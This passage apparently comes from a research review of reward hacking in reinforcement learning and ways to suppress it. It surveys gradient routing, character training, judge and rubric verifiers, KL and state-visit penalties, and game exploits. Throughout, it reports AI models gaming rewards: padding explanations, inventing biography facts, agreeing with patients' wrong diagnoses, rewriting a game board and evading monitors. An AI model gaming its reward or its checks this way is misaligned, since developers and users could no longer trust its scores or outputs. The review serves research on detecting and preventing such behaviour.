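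Genuine performance also rose. With the exploit unavailable, the routed model solved an average of 79.2% of problems over eight runs, up from 60.2% before training. That is a gain of 19 points, although the paper's main text reports about 16. Without any suppression, two of three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate ended far below the starting model's. The paper did not compare routing with a clean run in this game.

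Routing clearly reduced hacking, but the gain in skill may have come from other parts of the setup. A control run had the same two sets of neurons and deleted one of them, but updated both on every rollout. It solved about as many problems as the routed model but still hacked in roughly 22% of rollouts.

The paper also reports the models' results on hackable versions of HumanEval and Leetcode that were not used in training. The table gives percentages for genuine performance (HumanEval problems solved and hidden Leetcode tests passed) and for the hacking rate. Preventative steering adds a "hacking" direction to the model's internal activations during training and removes it afterwards.

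| Training on the arithmetic game | HumanEval solved | HumanEval hacked | Leetcode tests passed | Leetcode hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| Unsuppressed | 44.6 | 29.2 | 19.5 | 62.9 |
| Penalty | 70.7 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 39.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 61.1 | 6.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Preventative steering | 36.3 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 42.6 |
| Gradient routing | 68.9 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 9.9 |

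Inoculation prompting avoided most of the damage seen in the unsuppressed run but added little to the starting model's skill. Preventative steering reduced hacking but did not protect performance. Routing did well on both measures, but it included separate training on ordinary Leetcode problems so that the model would work with only the remaining neurons. A model trained only on those problems scored higher, at 75.1% on HumanEval and 46.4% on Leetcode, so routing's gains in this table may come from the extra practice. In the arithmetic game, leaving out that practice made no significant difference, and the model solved 77.8% of problems without it.

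The extra practice mattered more in six toy environments with a model of only 135 million parameters. For this practice, the paper used the same tasks, with the removable neurons switched off and a penalty for flagged hacks. Without it, genuine performance fell close to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third. With it, routing suppressed hacking better than the other methods but often left the model worse at the intended task than a penalty did.

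Routing can lower performance in two ways. Honest rollouts update both sets of neurons, so deletion can remove useful skill too. On four variants of the coding prompts, the full model hacked little more than the starting model, and deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. Routing also cannot make the model produce honest rollouts. In one version of a number-sorting task, the model attempted the hack even on prompts where the hack could not work, so it had no correct rollouts to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it restored the incentive to sort honestly.

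The method may extend to supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed, so the model's hacks cannot crowd out its honest attempts. In the paper's experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on agent transcripts, half of which contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts cheated on about 30% of tasks. The two models solved about the same number of tasks honestly. Without that prompt, the version without routing solved more tasks than the routed one, but each method had only one run and 99 test tasks.

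A 2026 blog post describes an attempt to do this without a monitor. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B in the Leetcode environment with two removable modules. It used pairs of hacked and honest solutions to set the modules' starting values, so that one would learn to hack and the other would learn to solve problems honestly. Deleting the first module after training lowered the hacking rate from 52.9% to 19.5%. The remaining model solved 17.2% of the test problems.

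Much of that reduction may not have come from attracting hacks to the right module. With the starting values reversed, the remaining model hacked in 22% of cases and solved 15% of problems, almost the same result. Such small differences are not reliable with only 32 test problems and 30 training steps. In an earlier setup, routing cut hacking to zero, but so did using a direction based on vampires and werewolves. The hacks in that setup came from another model, so almost any direction could separate them from the model's own work.

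### Teaching the model not to cheat

A developer could also try to give the model a character that resists hacking before training starts to reward hacks. Khursheed and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short written constitution, whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They fine-tuned it on documents about the rules and on answers that followed them, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the rules. One version of the constitution stated only that the rules were binding, and another derived them from a deeper value. The models trained on each version then went through 50 steps of training in coding environments that rewarded hacking.

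Character training did not prevent the models from learning to hack where training rewarded it, but it had some lasting effect on other tasks. On the coding tasks of Impossible-LiveCodeBench, which a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The two character-trained models, each given a constitution, reached 52% and 13%, a difference that Khursheed and colleagues consider no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On single-turn tasks unlike the training environments, mostly in ordinary language, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model.

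Continuing to teach the principles did not change how much the models hacked on the coding benchmarks either. In some runs, questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of each training step, and a judge rewarded answers that followed it. These were single-turn questions, so rewarding the same rule inside coding tasks might work better.

Training in the hackable environments raised scores on the original LiveCodeBench tasks, which measure ordinary coding skill, but lowered them on the original SWE-bench tasks, which measure the same thing. With the constitution questions mixed in, one model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 66% to 82%, and the other's SWE-bench score rose from 49% to 57%. Mixing in ordinary chat did not produce these gains. Hacking did not fall, so less hacking cannot explain the improvement. Only one model improved on each benchmark, which is too uneven to establish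 a general benefit.

Character training may make other forms of suppression harder. Monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on Impossible-SWEbench, mostly because those models hacked on tasks where cheating was harder to recognise. A developer who combined character training with a penalty for hacking could therefore miss more hacks.

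## Judges, rubrics and learned reward models

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or a biography is well written. For such tasks, the reward may come from a language model acting as judge, from a checklist that a judge applies, or from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers can suppress hacking by improving the judge or by limiting how far training goes. But researchers must then estimate genuine performance with a second judge or score, which may also be flawed. After hacking is suppressed, a model may score higher because its work improved, or only because its output looks better to the second judge.

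### Stopping before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as a model trains against an imperfect reward model. Human grading would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure the true reward, which rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve:

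R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and natural logarithms, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls to zero when d reaches 12.2. For any positive α and β, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at which it peaks.

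Stopping early is a form of suppression because it ends training before the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors at the expense of quality. In this example, it preserves a gain of 1.8 that further training would destroy. But the stopped model is only as good as the unsuppressed run was at that point. A KL penalty did no better in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It made the true reward level off sooner but did not raise the true reward reached at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

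A higher peak requires a better reward model. Larger reward models and more training data both helped, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. If K is the KL divergence that training allows and M is the number of labelled comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√ min(K, log M)

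Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises the gain by about 41%. The formula fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward.

Suppressing one visible symptom of reward hacking may not help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in performance with methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

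### Checklists for medicine and science

A rubric is a checklist written for one question, with a weight for each criterion. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, and the judge (or verifier) credits the first and third criteria, the reward is 0.7. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rewards of this kind. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but only for evaluation.

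With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less, levelled off and then began to decline. With the strong verifier, the two scores stayed close together and kept improving until near the end of training. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The most common error was crediting a criterion that had two requirements when the response met only one.

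The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. By this measure, the stronger verifier produced a better model, though stopping the weak-verifier run early would have recovered part of the difference. The stronger verifier also rejected fewer criteria that the panel accepted, so the gain did not come only from blocking false credit.

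In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges on the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Around 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, responses grew longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Even a verifier that applies such a rubric perfectly will reward padding. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, with about 76% of its weight on things to include, so some of the improvement there may also come from longer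 answers.

Even so, the stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, judges without a rubric rated overall quality 2.26 points below the starting model after training with the weak verifier, and 0.95 points below it after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Suppressing reward hacking therefore raised quality by about 1.3 points in each subject relative to the weak verifier, but both models trained with the strong verifier still scored below the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each of the four settings only once, and the judges may have biases, such as a preference for short answers. Such biases would less easily explain the loss of factual correctness.

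Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The method could protect against a weak verifier, but it cannot detect flaws in the rubric because it measures only how closely the model follows it.

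### Judges that operate a web page

A web page can look right in a screenshot even if its buttons do nothing. *The Verification Horizon* compared three judges as sources of reward for writing web pages. Two static judges could inspect only fixed material, such as screenshots and source code. For the third, interactive judge, a planning model wrote a list of actions for each page, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carried them out and recorded the results, and a judge model scored the recording and the code against a checklist.

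Training with the interactive judge led to higher test scores than training with either static judge. Under the static judges, the model wrote more and more styling and scripting code, which raised the scores those judges gave. Output length stayed stable under the interactive judge, which gave little credit for extra code that didn't make the page work better.

Part of the higher test score could still reflect appearance. If the test judge resembled the interactive judge, the model trained with the interactive judge had an advantage. Human ratings are better evidence, and the Qwen Team collected some in a simpler experiment. A version of Qwen-Plus wrote four pages for each task, the interactive judge chose the best, and the model trained on the chosen pages. Its score rose from 78 to 84 on a human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 on an automated benchmark. But these gains are relative to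 the starting model, and training on pages chosen by a static judge might have produced similar ones.

The Qwen Team's results for a static judge also show why agreement with people can be a misleading test of a judge. Using a rubric, the judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human evaluators did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. (The agreement figures presumably count ties as a separate outcome, since guessing between two options would reach 50%.) Errors on single pages can cancel out in an average over 671 tasks, but they do not cancel in GRPO, which compares individual responses to the same task.

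### Medical chat

Wong and colleagues tested monitors on the same model in two environments besides Leetcode. In the first, the model answers patients' questions, each of which ends with a suggested diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if a judge finds it consistent with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The exploit is to agree with the patient's wrong diagnosis.

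The best monitors combined a more sensitive threshold with easier training questions. One used a language-model judge and cut hacking by 23.2 percentage points compared with the unsuppressed run, with no effect on performance. Another used a probe to screen out flagged responses, which cut hacking by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. Both reduced hacking to about the level of the clean run.

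Performance here is the share of answers that agree with the physician's on questions without a suggested diagnosis. This measures medical knowledge but not the intended benefit of suppression, which is that the model stops endorsing patients' mistakes. That benefit is real, but it is unclear how many more correct answers it produces, because a model can reject the patient's diagnosis and still give a wrong one.

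The rewards may explain why the model's medical knowledge did not improve. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis earned only half as much as a correct answer, unlike a hack in the Leetcode environment, so the model had an incentive to learn medicine even in the unsuppressed run.

The measure seems reasonably sound, since human judgements matched the automated judge's 96% of the time in a blind check of 50 answers. However, the same judge model supplied the training reward, so any remaining weakness in the judge could affect both the training and the measure.

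### Biographies

In the second environment, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a well-known person. One language model extracts the factual claims, up to a limit, and another checks them against the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. Three scores between 0 and 1 make up most of the reward:

- **Detail:** the number of claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Correctness:** the share of claims that the article supports.
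- **Quality:** a judge's rating of the paragraph.

Wong and colleagues give each biography the model writes three scores. The clean environment weights the scores equally, and the flawed one counts detail twice. A small penalty discourages very simple sentences. The model responds to the extra weight on detail by filling the paragraph with invented dates, names and awards. A biography counts as a hack if it scores above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for correctness.

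The best judge monitor cut the hacking rate by 86.2 points, but the performance measure also fell. That measure is an equally weighted total that includes the penalty.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Unsuppressed | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Best judge monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Best probe monitor | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.36 |
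| Clean | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | about 1.40 at most |

The total is higher for the hacked model because it rises with the number of claims, whether or not they are true. The unsuppressed run even scores higher than the clean run, which trained on exactly this total. The measure of performance therefore has a weaker form of the flaw in the training reward.

Multiplying the averages gives rough counts for each biography. The unsuppressed model made at least 14 claims, fewer than two of them supported. With the best judge monitor, it made about six claims, about two of them supported. Suppression therefore removed roughly nine unsupported claims and left the number of supported ones almost unchanged. A reader would almost certainly prefer the biographies written under suppression, and the rise in quality from 0.39 to 0.55 is consistent with that. The clean run did better still, with nearly three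 supported claims out of fewer than six.

These counts probably understate how much was true, because the checker rejected anything missing from the opening of the article. The improvement also came partly from other changes. Wong and colleagues replaced 500 of the hardest training biographies with easier ones, although they found the judge's sensitivity and strength critical to suppression. The probe hardly worked, reducing hacking by 9 points and leaving correctness at 0.11.

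### Explanations with an exact score

In most open-ended tasks, researchers cannot know how far a judge's score is from the truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could calculate this error. A program allows or blocks an action according to ten features of the request, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. Because the researchers know the full program, they can work out every smallest set of features that settles the decision.

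The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that the explanation cites:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also deducts points for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision and no other set does. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1. One that cites eight features, including all three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.375, and scores 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision would give both full marks.

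Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either the exact score or one of several degraded verifiers as the reward. In the runs with degraded verifiers, they also computed the exact score for every rollout but did not train on it. The table gives the exact score on 96 held-out cases, with two values where they ran two seeds.

| Verifier used in training | Exact score |
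|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Asks only whether the features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |

In the first run, the verifier that checked only whether the features were enough gave a score of 0.940, while the exact score was 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing an average of 7.5 features by the end of that run and 8.6 by the end of the second, up from 5 or 6. When trained on the exact score, it cited about four. Replacing the lenient verifier with the exact one therefore made the explanations better, by about 0.22 on average, as well as shorter.

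Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so almost every rollout earned full reward. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, as happens when every rollout in a group hacks.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited, and the exact formula did the rest of the scoring. The result comes from one run and is weak evidence that judges that rate overall quality would also be harmless.

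Random misreadings look more harmful here than random errors did in the earlier experiments on arithmetic and code. However, with ten features, a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of explanations. Training was also short, so the noise may only have delayed learning.

To predict such damage before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance, and the one that ignored padding chose wrongly about 21% of the time. At the same error rate, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too harshly. A generous verifier can reward a bad habit that the model can adopt, while a harsh one mostly wastes good examples.

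In ten further runs with a second implementation, the verifier that ignored padding again left the model below its control run every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. Seven of the ten differences were larger than two standard errors. Changes in model, numerical precision and training length did not explain why the original loss was so much larger.

Padding could also go undetected by the exact score on other tasks. When the models explained decisions from real access policies, the padded explanations had the highest combined score, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact score. The hacked model cited nearly every feature, so its recall was 0.965 and its precision tied for the lowest. On these policies, the combined score happened to reward trading precision for recall, much as the total did for the biographies.

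### Instructions followed without an answer

A verifier can also be exact but check only part of a task. On the benchmark IFBench, each prompt combines a request with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Given that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" to a request that it answered well without it, and the program gives such a reply full credit.

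In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this check supplies the training reward. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five settings and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Answer quality |
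|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint check only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Constraint check with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF, a suppression method, uses the starting model to estimate whether a response still answers the request. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. CALIF then calculates the likelihood the starting model assigns to each response given the request alone, averaged over the response's tokens. These two values are usually the lower and upper limits of an acceptable range.

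A response within the range earns a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. A response below the range keeps the ordinary reward but gets no bonus, because it may have drifted from the request. A response above the range earns nothing. The upper limit is necessary because very predictable text can be worthless. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood alone in Qwen3-1.7B, its answers more than tripled in length and became repetitive, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

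CALIF scored about 10 points lower than the unsuppressed run on constraint satisfaction and 1.6 points higher on quality. Some of the unsuppressed run's extra constraint points came from replies that met the constraints without answering the request. Compared with the starting model, CALIF scored 7.7 points higher on constraint satisfaction and about the same on quality, so the models did get better at working within constraints.

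A stronger KL penalty protected quality but prevented nearly all the learning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest penalty kept quality at its starting level of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. With CALIF, constraint satisfaction reached 28.8% and quality was 4.01. CALIF improved the trade-off between learning the measured part of the task and preserving the rest, unlike the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

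Three other benchmarks test more broadly because their rubrics cover both the constraints and the content of the answer. CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the constraint check alone did so in only 14. CALIF also beat the unsuppressed models in 41 of 45. The four exceptions were all in formatting, the skill closest to what the constraint check rewarded.

Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus for high ratings from a judge model. This usually produced higher quality ratings on IFBench than CALIF did, but the training judge used the same instructions as the evaluation judge, so some of the advantage may have come from learning what that judge rewards. Across all the benchmarks, CALIF beat both judge-based versions on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

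## Games and simulated control tasks

Games have exact scores, so researchers can measure an agent's play without relying on a judge. But an exact score can reward something other than what the designer wanted. Simulated control tasks, such as managing traffic, are just as precise, and researchers can define both a proxy reward and a true reward and calculate both for every run.

The best-known example of a misleading game score comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat race that awards points for hitting targets, not for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI suggested remedies such as learning from human demonstrations, but reported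 no test of how well the agent raced when circling no longer earned points.

Rewarding only the finish would remove the exploit, but it might leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that rewards that match the true goal exactly are often sparse and hard to learn from, so designers replace them with more frequent ones. DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to a reward of this kind, and notes that such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward depends on changes in some measure of progress. If the boat gained a point for every metre towards the finish and lost one for every metre back, a full circle would score zero, but the agent would still get some guidance before it first finished a race.

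Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network and combines the highest-scoring versions. One agent for the game Qbert completed the first level and then jumped around in a way that triggered a bug worth close to a million points. The agent scored poorly in 22 of 30 tests with different starting conditions. One run averaged 263,242 points, which is about the average of eight scores near a million and 22 zeros. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

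The 22 low scores may reflect weak ordinary play, but an agent that could play well would also score badly if it had given up ordinary play for the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not report a test with the bug fixed.

### More capable agents, lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards and measured the true reward separately. The four environments were the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment for diabetes. The table shows whether true reward fell as the agents' networks got larger.

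| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No |
| | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
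| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. When the proxy reward was average speed, small networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the passengers stuck.

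Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration lowered true reward in the traffic simulation, and better information about infections lowered it slightly in the COVID simulation. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower true reward, but longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised it and then lowered it.

True reward often fell suddenly, so a test on a small agent might show no benefit from repairing the proxy even if a larger agent would gain a great deal. Pan and colleagues did not retrain their agents with repaired rewards, so they measured the damage from reward hacking but not how much of it suppression would prevent. They also tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector performed close to chance or worse on at least one task, and they warn that detectors would need to withstand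 an agent trained against them.

### Limiting which states an agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a way to suppress reward hacking in the traffic, COVID and diabetes simulations. Their agent receives the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The penalty discourages behaviour that drivers hardly ever show, such as stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp. The proxy is less reliable for such behaviour.

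They prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Gains in the true and proxy rewards are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The correlation between the two rewards under the base policy is r, and χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from that policy. If r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

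The usual KL penalty compares the action probabilities of the agent and the base policy, but Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each reaches each state and what it does there. In their diabetes simulation, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. To estimate the difference in visited states, they train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and lower the reward where the two differ.

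They also used a small grid game in which a robot should water tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. Higher values are better, and those for traffic and diabetes are in thousands. Both limits use the χ² measure.

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | Limit on action probabilities | Limit on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
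|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent ended well below the base policy when trained without a limit, and above it when trained with a limit on visited states and actions. This limit closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the COVID simulation. Limiting action probabilities also prevented agents from falling well below the base policy, but did not improve on it in the COVID or diabetes tasks.

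In the tomato game, the limited agent even beat the one trained on the true reward. Staying near a sensible base policy may have made good behaviour easier to find.

The results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer would need the true reward to choose. However, limits on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths, so a rough guess may be enough with that method.

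For a chatbot that gives a single reply, limiting actions and limiting visited states are equivalent. In the language-model experiment, the true reward was 16.4 for the base policy, 9.2 without a limit, 16.8 with a KL penalty, and 16.9 with a χ² penalty, so the choice between the two penalties made little difference.

Developers can also use human preferences to repair a proxy reward, but they need feedback on more than the exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that a method called RRM did not improve performance in the tomato game. RRM collected feedback on attempts by the current agent, which always went to the sprinkler, so the corrections covered only that part of the grid. Another method, PBRR, achieved near-optimal performance with relatively few preferences.

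### Moving the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if a shortcut also earns that reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which only reaching a coin earns reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill while pursuing the wrong goal.

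Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It is not strictly reward hacking, because the agent scored poorly even on the training reward once the coin moved.

The remedy was to vary the coin's position during training. When the coin was placed at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere.

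Other shortcuts were harder to break. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it within a wider area. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

A small share of altered levels may be enough in CoinRun because the shortcut never pays more than the intended behaviour. An agent that seeks the coin can earn the full reward on every level, while one that runs right misses some coins. A hack may be harder to discourage because it can pay more than honest play. Suppose circling in CoastRunners earns 1.2 times as much as racing, and the designer closes the lagoon in a fraction q of races. If circling earns nothing in those races, its average reward is:

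1.2 × (1 − q)

Racing yields more reward only if q is more than one sixth. Even then, an agent that can see whether the lagoon is open could learn to circle when it is and race when it isn't.

### Language-model agents in games

Apart from the arithmetic game Countdown-Code, few recent experiments with language-model agents in games compare genuine performance with and without an exploit. Most either record how often models cheat or train them with the exploit available throughout.

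Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games. In one game, a boat is meant to complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden reward, which measures real progress around the track, ended near 0. Completing laps would have brought the hidden reward to about 50.

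Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. The observed reward may be a simpler explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that they did not train on the game, completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.4 but an observed reward of only 24.1. The exploit earned almost as much observed reward, so training might not have favoured laps even if the smaller models had found them. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the maximum observed reward is about 50, which would give a stronger incentive, but none of their models came close to it.

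They report no training run with this exploit closed. Without training, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. The original prompt had not stated this goal, so the model may have improved because it understood the task better rather than because it gave up an exploit.

Removing an exploit also does not guarantee that a model learns the task. In another of their games, the observed reward matched the true goal, but most models still learned to walk into water because they received fewer penalty points for dying quickly than for wandering around.

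Larger models sometimes did better, although they had often done worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments. In a game where a shortcut incurred a penalty only under supervision, the hidden reward stayed near zero for the smallest models but reached about 25 for the 14-billion-parameter model. That model's observed reward was still higher, at about 40, so it became better at the real task while continuing to use the exploit.

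In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits, such as a file containing the answer or the opponent's instructions, in 21 text games. They tested 12 models, without training them, on sets of three consecutive games. On average, models used an exploit in 17.2% of these sets and won 52.1% of the games in which they did not hack.

This win rate may overstate how well the models would play with the exploits removed. In a separate experiment on three of the games, most models hacked more as difficulty rose, so the games played without hacking were probably easier on average. Replaying the same games without the planted exploits would be a fairer test.

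*Reinforcement Learning Environment with LLM-Controlled Adversary in D&D 5th Edition Combat* (2025) compares trained agents, although language models controlled only their opponents. Agents trained against a rule-based opponent learned to exploit its bugs. Those trained against GPT and Mistral models did better in tournaments, but one trained against a LLaMA model did not. Changing the opponent also changed the tactics the agents practised against, so the improvement may not have come from removing the bugs.

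### When an exploit counts as skill

Finding an exploit is sometimes, but not always, part of playing a game well. In Breakout, one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents made a hole at the side of the wall and shot the ball through it to score quickly, which they regarded as good play. Another agent, playing Qbert, repeatedly jumped to its death so that an enemy would follow, because killing the enemy earned enough points to replace the lost life. This worked within the game but kept the agent from completing the level. A model in *Winning at All Cost* (2025) rewrote a tic-tac-toe board to give itself a winning position, which did not show skill at tic-tac-toe.

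Blocking the CoastRunners exploit would lower the agent's score but could help it win races. Researchers therefore have to define the intended task before they can say whether suppressing the exploit improved performance.

In simulations of diabetes treatment, Pan and colleagues treated lower cost as the true goal and lower health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true goal and used a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin. An agent that spent more on insulin to keep a patient healthy could therefore count as hacking in the first study but as succeeding in the second.

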